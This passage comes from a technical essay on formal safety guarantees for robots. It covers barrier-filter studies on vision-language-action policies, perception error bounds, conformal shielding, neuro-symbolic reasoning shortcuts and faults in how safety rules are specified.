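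Omohundro gave a different answer in a comment on Ammann's post. Engineers design much of the world, so they don't have to model it as they find it. For example, chip makers follow design rules that make circuits behave predictably. For the braking robot, engineers could lay a rough floor, keep liquids out of the building and measure the grip every week. This is probably the most practical way to make premise 1 true, though it suits a warehouse much better than a home.

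Dickson supports his objection about starting conditions by noting that researchers at Google took years to map a millionth of a human brain, and that the map filled 1.4 petabytes. Ammann replies that only exact predictions need such data. Her reply holds for a guard around people, which can assume a maximum walking speed and needs no map of anyone's brain. But the guard has to be cautious and treat everyone as if they might walk straight at the robot.

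The same exchange took place over viruses. Dickson argues that predicting a new virus's harm would require simulating 36 trillion cells for years. Ammann proposes checking only whether any of the virus's proteins could let it enter a human cell, and concedes that this test would also reject some helpful gene therapies. In both cases the bound is easier to justify than the prediction, but it forbids many safe things.

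Dickson also expects guarantees to hold only for short periods. This objection is weak against guards, because they only have to look ahead to the next check, as does the switching rule for a fallback controller. It is stronger against claims about probability, because any fixed risk per hour adds up over time.

Dickson would find the programme more reasonable if its advocates promised rough estimates of failure rates instead of proofs. Ammann calls this a false choice, since one can prove an upper limit on a probability, as robust shielding does. That limit depends on a confidence level and on representative samples, so it falls between the estimate Dickson would accept and the certainty he attributes to his opponents.

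Dickson and Ammann differed on whether AI could supply the missing models. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but not, short of superintelligence, with modelling and specification. Ammann expected AI assistants to draft models for people to audit and to search for counterexamples. AI has since become very good at proofs, as both foresaw, but that does little to help in the wet-floor case, where the problem was the model. An AI assistant could remind the designers to include friction, but someone would still have to measure it.

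Even a sound model may not match the actual robot. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that their robot matches the one in the proof, with no manufacturing defects or hidden changes, and concludes that physical guarantees need continuous inspection. Ammann suggests cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware. These can show that nobody has altered the software, but they don't detect when wear reduces a brake's deceleration from 3 to 2 m/s². Dickson is right that robots need continuous inspection, but inspecting brakes is ordinary maintenance and hardly a reason to give up on proofs.

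Ammann herself limits the approach to fields with solid science and no chaotic behaviour, such as power grids and supply chains. She considers it less suitable where the outcome depends on what individual people do. By that standard, the approach is well suited to a guard that keeps a warehouse robot from hitting shelves, but poorly suited to a general guarantee for a robot that cares for someone at home.

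One critic, who had turned down an offer to co-author the position paper, called the proposal "vaporware" in the comments. This was a request for a working demonstration, which a British research programme had set out to provide. The critic also said that run-time monitoring would be pointless if the proposal's advocates really believed they had a guarantee. That objection fails because the theorems in this field hold only under certain conditions, and a monitor checks whether those conditions are met.

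### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 with £59 million and Dalrymple as its director. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. The University of Oxford reported in April 2025 that nine teams would develop quantitative guarantees for such uses (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*).

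The programme then changed course twice. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained why it had stopped the part that was to train specialised AI systems. Dalrymple had come to expect that general models would soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway, and that he would probably fund none of the applicants. The £18 million set aside for this work went to software tools for modelling and proof. ARIA later dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved its demonstrations to cybersecurity. The first-round projects, such as one on pharmaceutical supply chains, may run to their scheduled end.

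In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that the programme changed direction because AI had advanced faster than the original plan assumed and because international agreement to put powerful AI behind verified gatekeepers had become less likely. She now directs the programme, and Dalrymple is a technical adviser. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme currently funds eight cybersecurity teams with £22 million, and their targets include code that runs on millions of Android devices. ARIA has also opened a rolling call for more projects.

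These projects mostly avoid the difficulty with premise 1, because software matches its formal description far more closely than a floor does. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks on a crewed helicopter. That result supports premise 5, that the guard runs correctly, but is not evidence that the helicopter would clear a hill. The current programme has thus moved towards a part of the proposal that Zac Hatfield-Dodds, one of its sharpest critics, already supported. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he broadly favoured using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

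ARIA cancelled the second round before anyone could run it, so the change is not evidence that guarantees for physical systems fail. But Dickson's challenge still lacks the demonstration that might have answered it. The revised thesis mentions "robotics in human environments" only in an appendix of possible applications. Ammann leaves open whether there will be another call for applications in 2027, when the programme is due to end.

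## When the robot misperceives its surroundings

A guard's proof applies to the real robot only if the guard has correct information about objects and distances. Suppose the braking robot's sensor overstates distances by 0.2 m. The guard brakes fully when the reading falls to 0.375 m, but the obstacle is then only 0.175 m away. The robot hits it at about 1.1 m/s, even though the proof is correct and the brakes and floor perform as modeled.

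Barrier filters for VLAs are a good test of this premise, because researchers have proved theorems about them and also counted their collisions.

### A proof about one named obstacle

AEGIS, the filter that *VLSA* introduced in December 2025, builds its barrier from camera images. A vision-language model receives the instruction and an image of the scene, and identifies the object that most endangers the motion, such as a red milk carton. A detector locates that object, and depth cameras supply points on its surface. The software discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, keeps the largest cluster and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses it. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper. The barrier function is positive while a plane separates the two ellipsoids, and a quadratic program corrects each command, as in other barrier filters.

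The theorem guarantees that the gripper will never touch the obstacle, provided that the software has picked the right obstacle and filtered the points precisely, and that each ellipsoid fully encloses the real object. The software discards a fifth of the points to remove stray measurements, but this can also remove the handle of a mug, and then the ellipsoid no longer encloses the whole mug.

The same researchers built SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm does 16 household tasks with an obstacle either near the target object or directly in the way. Each task is run 50 times with each obstacle placement, for a total of 1,600 episodes. They used AEGIS to filter π0.5, the policy that did best in LIBERO-Safety. When the gripper could move but not rotate, the robot avoided collision in 77.9% of episodes with the filter and 18.7% without it. With full motion, the figures were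 68.9% and 17.1%. The filter also raised task success, from 50.9% to 68.1% without rotation and from 57.8% to 67.5% with full motion, partly because the unfiltered robot often knocked over objects that then hid its target.

Collisions still occurred in 22–31% of episodes, even though the filter has a proof that it prevents them. *VLSA* attributes these collisions mainly to perception rather than the control method. The software sometimes chose the wrong obstacle, misjudged its position or modelled it with too small an ellipsoid. Parts of the arm that the theorem does not cover also hit things occasionally.

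*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) provides a way to check this explanation. Agarwal ran similar filters on the same 1,600 episodes, first with geometry estimated from images and then with the exact geometry from the simulator. One filter guarded only the gripper, and the other used five ellipsoids to guard the gripper, wrist and forearm. The table shows the share of episodes with a collision.

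| Guarded parts | Geometry from images | Exact geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper only | 31.3% | 21.9% |
| Gripper, wrist and forearm | 25.2% | 14.4% |

Perfect perception removed less than half of the remaining collisions in either version, so perception errors explain only some of them. The elbow and upper arm had no guard. The filter also held each command for 0.05 seconds and only approximated how the links would move.

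The benchmark records a collision whenever the obstacle moves by more than 1 mm, whether or not the robot touched it. In Agarwal's tests with moving hazards, the simulator recorded contact between robot and hazard in only 48% of the filtered episodes that counted as collisions. In the others, something the robot was carrying or had pushed may have disturbed the hazard. These episodes are still failures for the user, but they do not contradict a theorem about the gripper.

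### Guarding the whole arm and what it holds

In September 2026, Wilkinson and colleagues presented VLPSA, which guards the whole arm and doesn't need to pick out one obstacle. It divides the workspace into small cells, marks the occupied ones and computes a barrier function h by solving Poisson's equation,

∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y² + ∂²h/∂z² = f, with h = 0 on every obstacle surface,

where f is negative throughout the free space. The solution behaves like the temperature in an evenly heated room whose surfaces are all kept at zero degrees. It is positive everywhere in the air and falls smoothly to zero at each surface, as a barrier function must.

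The filter can't check every point on the robot, so it checks a set of sample points chosen so that every part of the surface is within ε of one of them. It also enlarges every obstacle by ε. If the sample points stay out of the enlarged obstacles, the whole surface stays clear of the real ones. When the gripper picks something up, the software adds sample points around that object. The proof assumes that the object does not slip and that the map never shows an obstacle as smaller than it is.

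Wilkinson and colleagues compared the filters on SafeLIBERO with full motion.

| Filter | Collision avoided | Task completed | Completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| AEGIS | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA, held objects ignored | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

VLPSA had a third as many collisions as AEGIS, and most of the difference came from protecting held objects. AEGIS completed more tasks, but the two completed about as many without a collision. VLPSA's effect on task success varied. In the tasks that vary the target object, success fell from 49.5% without a filter to 39.0% with it, although the share completed without a collision rose from 20.8% to 38.2%. The robot sometimes kept trying to grasp an object that the filter blocked it from touching.

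The 73.0% for AEGIS is not a replication of the original 68.9%, because Wilkinson and colleagues changed the test in four ways. They excluded simulator contacts where the visible shapes did not meet, adjusted the success criteria, ran every controller at 100 steps a second instead of 20, and gave AEGIS the obstacle's name. The unfiltered policy's score also rose, from 17.1% to 23.1%. Agarwal kept the original way of counting collisions but used a different vision-language model, and found that AEGIS avoided collisions in 69.3% of episodes, close to the original result. Wilkinson and colleagues' test is still informative because it shows that AEGIS collided in 27% of episodes even when it had the right name for the obstacle.

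Wilkinson and colleagues give three reasons for VLPSA's remaining collisions. The cameras never observed some obstacles, some objects slipped in the gripper, and the simulator wrongly gives objects invisible outlines slightly larger than their visible shapes. When the arm touched such an outline, it stopped following its commands accurately and could then hit the object itself.

They also ran VLPSA on a real arm with two laser scanners and two stereo cameras. In one continuous trial, a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace while the robot completed two pick-and-place tasks, and the barrier function stayed positive throughout. The trial shows that the system can run fast enough on real sensor data, but it does not establish a collision rate.

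The real system also has to delete from its map any points close to the robot's arm and everything inside the boxes that a detector draws around the target object and its destination. Otherwise, the robot would treat its own arm as an obstacle and could never grasp anything. A person's finger inside one of those boxes would presumably be deleted too, and the filter would no longer protect it.

### Hazards that move

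AEGIS fits its ellipsoid once, at the start of an episode. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when the obstacle then moves. They added scenes to SafeLIBERO in which an obstacle travels across the workspace for 1.5 seconds. Without a filter, the robot collided in 76% of these episodes, averaged over the four groups of tasks. With a filter whose ellipsoid was perfect but never moved, it still collided in 71%.

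Their own filter reduced it to 27% by updating every object's position at each step. It treats everything as an obstacle except the object the policy is about to handle, which it identifies by reading one of the VLA's many attention heads, small units that weight some parts of the input more heavily than others. Park and colleagues found one head in π0.5 that consistently gives the most weight to the part of the image showing the current target. Reading this head takes less than a millisecond, whereas asking a separate vision-language model at every step would be too slow.

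In exchange for this speed, the guard is less independent of the network. It stops protecting an object if the attention head wrongly marks that object as the target. Park and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping every object protected when the head doesn't clearly identify a target. In static scenes, the robot collided in 27% of episodes with their filter and 21% with the fixed filter, which had exact information from the simulator. Their filter guards only the gripper, and they describe their barrier as a practical margin, not a formal certificate.

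Agarwal's filter also follows the hazard, but with less computation. It fits one ellipsoid at the start, then shifts it every five steps by tracking a few points in the camera image. The tests covered six conditions, from a stationary hazard to one that moved 300 mm away, with 624 episodes in each. The moving hazards travelled at 50 mm/s. Averaged over the six conditions, collisions fell from 65.62% of episodes to 27.27%, and the share of tasks completed without a collision rose from 29.35% to 50.43%. Under a narrower count that includes only recorded contacts between robot and hazard, collisions fell from 53.85% to 13.17%.

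A small physical robot arm touched the hazard in 11 of 16 trials without the filter and in 3 of 16 with it. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. But with so few trials, the true contact rate with the filter could be anywhere from 4% to 46%. The arm completed 13 of 16 tasks without the filter and 11 of 16 with it.

Agarwal does not claim that the theorem covers these tests. The theorem requires a fixed hazard, exact knowledge of the robot's state and the hazard's shape, a safe start, a solution at every moment and commands that change continuously. The tested filter estimates the shape from images, holds each command for a fixed time, approximates the motion of the arm's links and updates the hazard's position only four times a second. Between updates, the hazard, moving at 50 mm/s, travels just over a centimetre, while a person's hand moving at 1 m/s would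 travel 25 cm.

The filter also has no fallback for when no command satisfies all the constraints. It logs the event and lets the policy's original command through, which removes the protection when the arm has the least room to manoeuvre. Park and colleagues stop the arm instead. This is usually safer for an arm bolted to a table, although a stationary arm can't avoid an approaching hazard.

Errors in image-based tracking account for few of the remaining collisions in these tests. When the hazard moved 300 mm away, collisions occurred in 22.4% of episodes with the filter, and exact knowledge of the hazard's shape and motion reduced this only to 18.4%. But averages can hide serious naming errors. In six of the 624 episodes, the vision-language model gave a plausible but wrong name, and the filter guarded a different object. The barrier condition could hold perfectly in such an episode even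 though the filter was not guarding the hazard.

### When a correction confuses the policy

A filter's corrections can also make the policy fail at its task. *VLSA* describes a robot that avoids an obstacle by rising higher than it ever did in training. The camera images are then unfamiliar, and the policy may behave erratically and never return to its task. In Agarwal's tests without moving hazards, the robot avoided the hazard but failed its task in 1.5% of episodes without a filter and 21.9% with one. The barrier theorem still holds, but a robot that often fails its task after a correction is of limited use.

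Huang, Chang and colleagues published a remedy in *Intervention-Robust VLA* (November 2026). They trained the policy on demonstrations that reach the goal in more varied ways, so that it could continue from wherever the filter pushed it. Every policy started with 50 ordinary demonstrations of a task and received 150 more. The additional demonstrations were either ordinary, varied by curving or swinging to one side with no obstacle present, or recorded while a person steered the robot around an obstacle by different routes.

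They tested the policies on a real arm with an obstacle blocking the direct path, using the same kind of perception and filter as AEGIS. Each figure for π0.5 below is the share of 20 runs that completed the task without a collision.

| Extra demonstrations | Filter | Sponge into basket | Close a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary | yes | 5% | 5% |
| Varied paths, no obstacle | yes | 65% | 75% |
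| Routes around an obstacle | yes | 75% | 90% |

The unfiltered policy collided in every run. The filter alone prevented every collision but almost always left the robot unable to finish the task, and the varied demonstrations restored most of its ability to do so. A second policy, GR00T N1.5, finished more often with the filter alone, at 40% in both tasks, and the varied demonstrations raised this to 70–90%.

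Huang and colleagues support the method with a simple proposition. Let p₀ be the distribution of situations in ordinary demonstrations, p_v the distribution in the varied ones and p_s the distribution the robot meets when the filter is running. If a fraction β of the demonstrations are varied, the policy trains on

(1 − β)p₀ + βp_v.

If p_v is closer to p_s than p₀ is, so is this mixture. Nobody can check that condition before collecting the data, because p_s depends on the policy, the filter and the scene. The experiments are therefore the main evidence. One suggests that designers may not need varied demonstrations for every task. A policy trained on obstacle-avoiding demonstrations of the sponge task and ordinary demonstrations of the drawer task closed the drawer safely in 65% of runs, compared with 5% after training on ordinary demonstrations alone.

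The filter was still needed with the better demonstrations. Without it, π0.5 avoided collisions in only 65–80% of runs with familiar obstacles and 35–50% with unfamiliar ones. With it, there were no collisions in the 240 runs with familiar obstacles, which covered both policies, both tasks and all three kinds of demonstration. This is a much better record than AEGIS had in simulation, probably because each scene had one prominent obstacle. The result rules out collision rates above about 1.2% in such scenes, but provides little evidence about how the filter would perform in a cluttered kitchen.

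### Symbols attached to the wrong things

A symbolic planner or shield depends on perception in another way, because its symbol "pedestrian" has to refer to pedestrians. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) defines a reasoning shortcut as a wrong assignment of symbols that still produces the right decisions. The driving network that Marra and colleagues cite, which represents pedestrians as red lights, is an example.

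The network turns an image into symbols, and a fixed rule, such as "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", turns the symbols into an action. Shortcuts arise when engineers train the network only on the final action, without checking whether the symbols are correct.

| Scene | Intended symbols | Symbols under a shortcut | Action in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | none | none | go |
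| Red light | red light | red light | stop |
| Pedestrian | pedestrian | red light | stop |
| Both | pedestrian, red light | red light | stop |

Many other assignments work equally well. The empty road must produce no symbols, but each of the other three scenes can produce "pedestrian", "red light" or both. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments with perfect accuracy, only one of which is intended. More images of the same kind don't help. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) points out that the shortcut fits even a training set that contains every possible case.

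The error becomes dangerous when engineers reuse the symbols in an ambulance that may pass red lights, because the ambulance would then drive at the pedestrian. A household robot that learned to stop for both people and closed doors could have the same problem if its next task allowed it to push doors open.

A shortcut can also make a formal proof worthless. Suppose a verifier checks the rule "whenever the pedestrian symbol is on, the car stops". If the network never turns that symbol on, the verifier will correctly find that the rule always holds, even if the car doesn't stop for pedestrians. Marconato and colleagues warn that wrong symbols undermine this kind of verification.

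Training on a second task can remove the dangerous assignments. If the network also has to make the right decisions for the ambulance, a red light alone must produce only the "red light" symbol, and any scene with a pedestrian must turn on the "pedestrian" symbol. Only four of the 27 assignments remain, and all four identify pedestrians correctly. This works only if the designers think of the second task in advance.

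The direct solution is to label the symbols themselves in the training images. According to *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), this is the only general method that is sure to work, but such labels are rarely available. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) proposes an easier, partial fix, which makes the network uncertain wherever several assignments fit the data. The network might then give a pedestrian equal probabilities of being a pedestrian and a red light. A cautious guard could treat anything with a substantial probability of being a pedestrian as one, which would cause some unnecessary stops.

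Many robots avoid this problem by using detectors that have already learned the names of objects from labelled images. Marra and colleagues note that concepts taken from such pretrained models can still carry over the models' mismatches in meaning.

### Allowing for a bounded error

If engineers know how wrong a measurement can be, they can build the error into the barrier. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, proved how to do this. Let x̂ be the estimated state and ε the largest possible distance between x̂ and the true state. The filter then accepts a command u only if

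∇h · (f(x̂) + g(x̂)u) − ε(L₁ + L₂‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂)).

The constants L₁ and L₂ measure how quickly the terms of the ordinary barrier condition can change between neighbouring states. The extra term covers the worst case within the error. It grows with the size of the command because a larger command based on a wrong state can do more harm.

For the braking robot with a distance error of up to 0.2 m and an exact speed, the condition amounts to subtracting 0.2 m from the margin. With α(h) = h, it becomes

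u ≤ a((h − 0.2)/v − 1).

At a measured distance of 1 m and a speed of 1.5 m/s, the robot must now brake at 2.15 m/s² instead of 1.75 m/s². It reaches full braking at a measured distance of 0.575 m, when the true distance is at least 0.375 m.

Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) tested the method on a real Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance itself, in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*. They drove it at 1 m/s towards a line 2 m from its origin, using a camera to estimate its position. With an ordinary filter, the estimated position stayed on the safe side while the Segway itself crossed the line. With a filter that allowed for an error of up to 0.4 m, both stayed on the safe side. The test clearly shows that a filter can succeed according to its own data and still fail, though it covers only one manoeuvre.

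The theorem requires a limit on the error in every state, whereas most machine-learning research studies the average error. Dean and colleagues suggest a model in which the error at a given state is at most

Lγ + σ/√n,

where n is the number of training examples within a distance γ of that state, and L and σ describe the learning method and the noise. Engineers therefore need dense data everywhere the robot might go, and halving the second term takes four times as many examples. In their simulated test, Dean and colleagues trained the perception system on 800 images and assumed a maximum error of 0.2. The robust filter kept the Segway safe, but the largest error during that run was 0.201, so even this controlled test slightly exceeded its assumption.

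They also assume that a single measurement uniquely determines the state. A camera image of a closed cupboard looks the same whether or not a child is standing behind it, so no function of that image can give the correct state in both cases.

The stricter condition may have no solution. If a box falls 0.4 m in front of the braking robot and the sensor reads 0.2 m too short, the condition requires braking at 3.75 m/s². The robot can't brake that hard, although full braking would stop it in time. Dean and colleagues let the filter violate the condition at a high penalty in such cases, but they acknowledge that the relaxed version does not necessarily enforce safety. For this robot, full braking would be better.

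Agarwal suggests adding error limits of this kind to VLA filters. The theorem requires a limit on the maximum error. In the tests with fixed hazards, the centre of the fitted ellipsoid was off by a median of about 2 cm, and a margin of that size would be easy to add. But when the software followed the wrong object, the error was the whole distance between the two objects.

### Acting on every state that might be true

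A shield can allow for uncertainty by tracking every state the robot might be in and permitting only actions that are safe in all of them. In the grid version of the braking robot, a robot at speed 2 with an exact reading of three free cells may either hold its speed or brake. If the reading can be wrong by one cell, there may be only two free cells. Holding speed would then cause a crash, so the shield permits only braking.

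The list can shrink as the robot moves. After braking, it has travelled one cell, so between one and three free cells remain. If the sensor now reads three, the true number is between two and four, and only two and three are in both ranges. A shield that stores past readings can therefore permit more actions than a shield that uses only the latest reading.

This method, a shield under partial observation, gives an absolute guarantee only if the true state is always on the list and some action is safe in all the listed states. For example, a drone may detect another aircraft ahead but be unable to tell on which side the aircraft will pass. There may be a safe turn for each case but none that is safe in both. The shield has to avoid such situations in advance, so engineers must compute it over sets of states instead of single states. A model with n states has up to 2ⁿ sets, which limits the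 exact method to small models.

Nobody can list every state that might have produced a camera image. Conformal prediction instead gives a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Suppose engineers want a range that contains the true distance 95% of the time. They collect 99 test images with known distances and sort the network's errors by size. The 95th smallest error becomes the margin on either side of every new estimate. If a new image comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls within the margin with at least 95% probability. This holds however inaccurate the network is, because larger errors produce a wider margin.

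*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) combines this technique with a shield. The perception system outputs a set of possible states that contains the true one with the chosen probability, and the shield uses that set to restrict the robot's actions. The paper evaluates the safety of the complete agent separately with a model checker.

That separate step is necessary because the 95% applies to one image. A robot that takes ten images a second would average about one wrong range every two seconds. Not every wrong range causes a collision, but a designer who wants at most a 1% chance of any wrong range in an hour has to divide that 1% among 36,000 images, which takes at least 3.6 million calibration images under the standard calculation. The errors are also likely to come in runs, since a detector that misses a person in dark clothing in one image will probably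 miss them in the next.

The probability is also an average over all the images. If infants are rare in the data, a detector could meet a 95% target while being right for 99% of adults and only 50% of crawling infants. The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change, and the guard can cause such a change itself, because its corrections can move a camera on the robot's arm to viewpoints missing from the calibration images.

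These methods help with an obstacle that no sensor can detect only if the guard treats unseen space as dangerous. A robot approaching a blind corner would have to assume that someone is about to step out. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 0.375 m while braking to a stop, and a person walking at 1 m/s covers 0.5 m in that time, so the robot must stay at least 0.875 m from the corner or slow down. If it can accelerate for up to 0.1 s before it reacts, the required distance rises to the 1.4 m given earlier. In a warehouse, engineers can widen the aisles or mount a sensor at the corner. In a furnished home, with hidden space behind sofas and doors, the robot would spend much of its time moving slowly.

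## Specifying which states are unsafe

A robot arm with perfect sensors and an exact model of its own motion can carry a full cup of water over an open laptop. The arm hits nothing, so its collision barrier stays positive and the safety theorem holds, but one jolt could spill the water and ruin the computer. The theorem doesn't cover this harm because the designers defined the unsafe set in terms of contact. A specification can also represent a harm with a poor proxy, forbid the task itself or contain conflicting rules.

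### Four faults in a specification

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, measured how little a collision filter helps with harms it doesn't cover. People steered a real robot arm holding a cup of water around a laptop and some books. Without a filter, the arm spent 59% of the time breaking either a collision rule or a common-sense rule, such as keeping water out of the space above electronics. A filter against collisions alone lowered this only to 42%.

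Suppose the designers now add a rule against spilling. They use tilt as a proxy because it is easy to measure, and limit it to 10°. But a cup can also spill when it is upright. If the cup has a sideways acceleration a, the water surface settles at an angle whose tangent is a/g. In a cup 8 cm wide and filled to 1 cm below the rim, the water reaches the rim when 4 cm × a/g = 1 cm, which happens at about 2.5 m/s². The braking robot slows at 3 m/s², so it would spill the water without breaking the rule. A skilled waiter would tilt the cup by about 17° while braking to keep the rim parallel to the water, but the rule forbids that. The rule also stops the robot from tilting a nearly empty cup past 10°, even when it would not spill.

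A safety rule can also forbid the robot's own task. A care robot has to touch a patient to wash their arm. If its designers reuse a warehouse rule against all contact with people, the goal lies inside the unsafe set. The safety proof still holds, but the robot can never wash anyone. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, so a robot that followed it strictly might refuse to perform life-saving surgery.

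The care robot's designers need to state when contact is acceptable, for instance

G(contact → (washing ∧ sponge_only ∧ slow)),

which means that whenever the robot touches the patient, it is washing, only the sponge makes contact and the arm moves slowly. They would also add a limit on contact force, a subject that industrial standards cover. Each exception relies on another symbol that the robot has to perceive correctly. If the robot wrongly concludes that it is washing, it may make contact that the original rule would have blocked.

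Rules that make sense separately can conflict. Suppose the braking robot is carrying the full cup upright at 1.5 m/s when a box lands 0.4 m in front of it. It must brake at 2.8 m/s² to avoid the box, but at no more than 2.5 m/s² to avoid a spill. If it avoids the spill, it hits the box at about 0.5 m/s. Designers can resolve this by ranking the rules, so that the robot spills the water to avoid the box. Without a clear ranking, it may do neither job. In Asimov's story *Runaround*, which Sermanet and colleagues retell, a robot ordered to fetch fuel from a dangerous pool runs in circles around it, unable to choose between obeying and protecting itself.

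Software can find rules that conflict with each other or forbid the task, because this requires only the specification and the environment model. It computes the invariant safe set and checks whether the robot can reach its goal without leaving it. This check cannot detect that the rules omit a harm or use a poor proxy for one, so someone has to compare the formal rules with what people want.

### How well people check formal rules

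*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can make this comparison. It used signal temporal logic, which adds times and measured quantities to temporal logic. For example, G[0,10](d > 0.5) means that the distance d exceeds 0.5 m throughout the first ten seconds.

Of the 62 participants, 13 were familiar with formal methods. Each participant checked 30 specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who stood still. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, whether some could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it. They earned more money for more correct answers.

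Participants averaged 45% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped after finding one winning plan. A safety reviewer who did the same could miss plans that cause harm.

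Familiarity with formal methods improved accuracy somewhat, but participants who had it were just as confident when they were wrong. Participants preferred indented English to raw formulas and decision trees, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols don't explain the poor results.

In a follow-up also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried active learning, in which people work through the material themselves. Average accuracy was 65%, with no significant difference between people who used active learning, with or without feedback, and those who did not. Siu told MIT News that the specifications in the original study were "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

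Some of the difficulty comes from the logic itself. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studied misunderstandings of linear temporal logic and warned that a verification tool blindly applies whatever property the user writes. According to Siu and colleagues, its participants often misunderstood operators such as "until". Take the formula

slow U clear,

which requires the robot to move slowly until the area is clear. Someone might assume that the robot will slow down again if a person returns. But the formula imposes nothing after the area is first clear, so a verifier would approve a robot that then speeds past the person. The designer probably meant G(person_near → slow).

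These studies tested people working by hand, but engineers normally use software. A model checker could have answered every capture-the-flag question exactly, because the rules of the game define what counts as winning. Nothing similar defines what counts as unsafe in a kitchen, so a person still has to judge whether the safety rules are right.

Software can make that judgement easier by turning formulas into examples. For "slow U clear", it could show the person returning and the robot speeding past, and ask whether this is acceptable. Given two candidate formulas, it could look for a situation that one permits and the other forbids. Siu and colleagues recommend testing similar aids, such as showing example runs beside a specification or asking people to choose between several specifications. However, an example can reveal a missing harm only if the software's model includes it, so a model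 that contains only positions will never show water landing on a keyboard.

### Common-sense rules from a language model

Language models contain everyday knowledge, such as that water damages laptops, so they can supply safety rules that designers forget. RoboGuard uses a language model to write temporal-logic rules about where a robot may go. Brunke and colleagues' semantic safety filter uses one to identify unsafe ways of moving an object, then enforces most of the resulting constraints with barrier functions.

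The system builds a labelled three-dimensional map from camera images. For each object on the map, it queries GPT-4o about 12 spatial relationships, such as whether the held object may go above, below or around it. It repeats each query and takes the majority answer. Other queries cover whether the robot should take extra care near the object and whether it may rotate what it is holding. When the robot holds a cup of water near a laptop, the answers require it to keep the cup out of the space above the laptop, take extra care near the laptop and keep the cup's orientation fixed.

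To turn "not above the laptop" into a barrier, the software extends the laptop's shape upwards beyond the robot's reach and encloses it in a smooth, box-like surface. In a simple case, the barrier is

h = (x/a)⁸ + (y/b)⁸ + (z/c)⁸ − 1,

where x, y and z are the hand's distances from the centre of the column, and a, b and c are half the column's width, depth and height. For a laptop 35 cm wide, a is 17.5 cm. At the height of the centre and midway between front and back, h is 1.9 if the hand is 20 cm to one side, which is safe, and about −1 if it is 10 cm to one side, which is unsafe. A barrier filter then corrects the robot's commands. Near objects that call for care, it lets h fall only a quarter as fast in one of the demonstrations.

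The table gives the share of time in which people steering the arm broke a geometric or common-sense rule, for some of the combinations tested.

| Held object | Objects nearby | No filter | Collision filter | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry sponge | books | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Cup of water | books | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Cup of water | laptop, books | 59% | 42% | 0% |
| Lit candle | balloons, paper towel | 50% | 50% | 0% |
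| Knife | balloons, paper towel | 49% | 31% | 0% |

Each filter had 40 runs across all combinations. The zeros show only that the arm obeyed the rules its software had produced, and those rules could still be incomplete. The system also penalizes turning the cup, which lowered the median rotation speed by 75% compared with holding a sponge, but it sets no hard limit on rotation. The barrier guarantee therefore covers the cup's position but not its tilt.

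Brunke and colleagues tested the language model on its own against more than 50 correct constraints they had written. When it answered one question at a time, it found 99% of them, but only 60% of the constraints it proposed were correct, and the rest were unnecessary. When it had to produce the whole list at once, it found 78%, and 29% of its proposals were correct. The researchers adjusted the final prompt until it was accurate enough on this dataset, so the model may find less than 99% of the correct constraints in new scenes.

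Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, and these figures measure only answers to multiple-choice questions. Translating sentences into arbitrary logical formulas leaves more room for error, as the failures of RoboGuard's rule-writing model showed. A stronger model can match a formula to a sentence more reliably, and a theorem prover can check whether two formulas are equivalent, but neither is enough if the sentence itself poorly describes what the designer wants.

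Unnecessary constraints are usually safer than missing ones, but they can make a robot useless. They did not slow people down in a small test of moving bottles, where people completed 132 transfers an hour with the filter and 120 without it. The share of time spent breaking rules also fell from 5% to zero with the filter. But in a crowded kitchen, needlessly forbidding the space above a third of the objects could leave the arm no path.

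### ASIMOV and written robot constitutions

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV project keeps the rules in ordinary language. To generate them, Sermanet and colleagues took everyday photographs from robots and people, used an image generator to add a hazard, such as a chainsaw on a table, and asked a language model to write rules that would prevent the harm. Software then combined the rules into a "constitution" that engineers place in a model's prompt.

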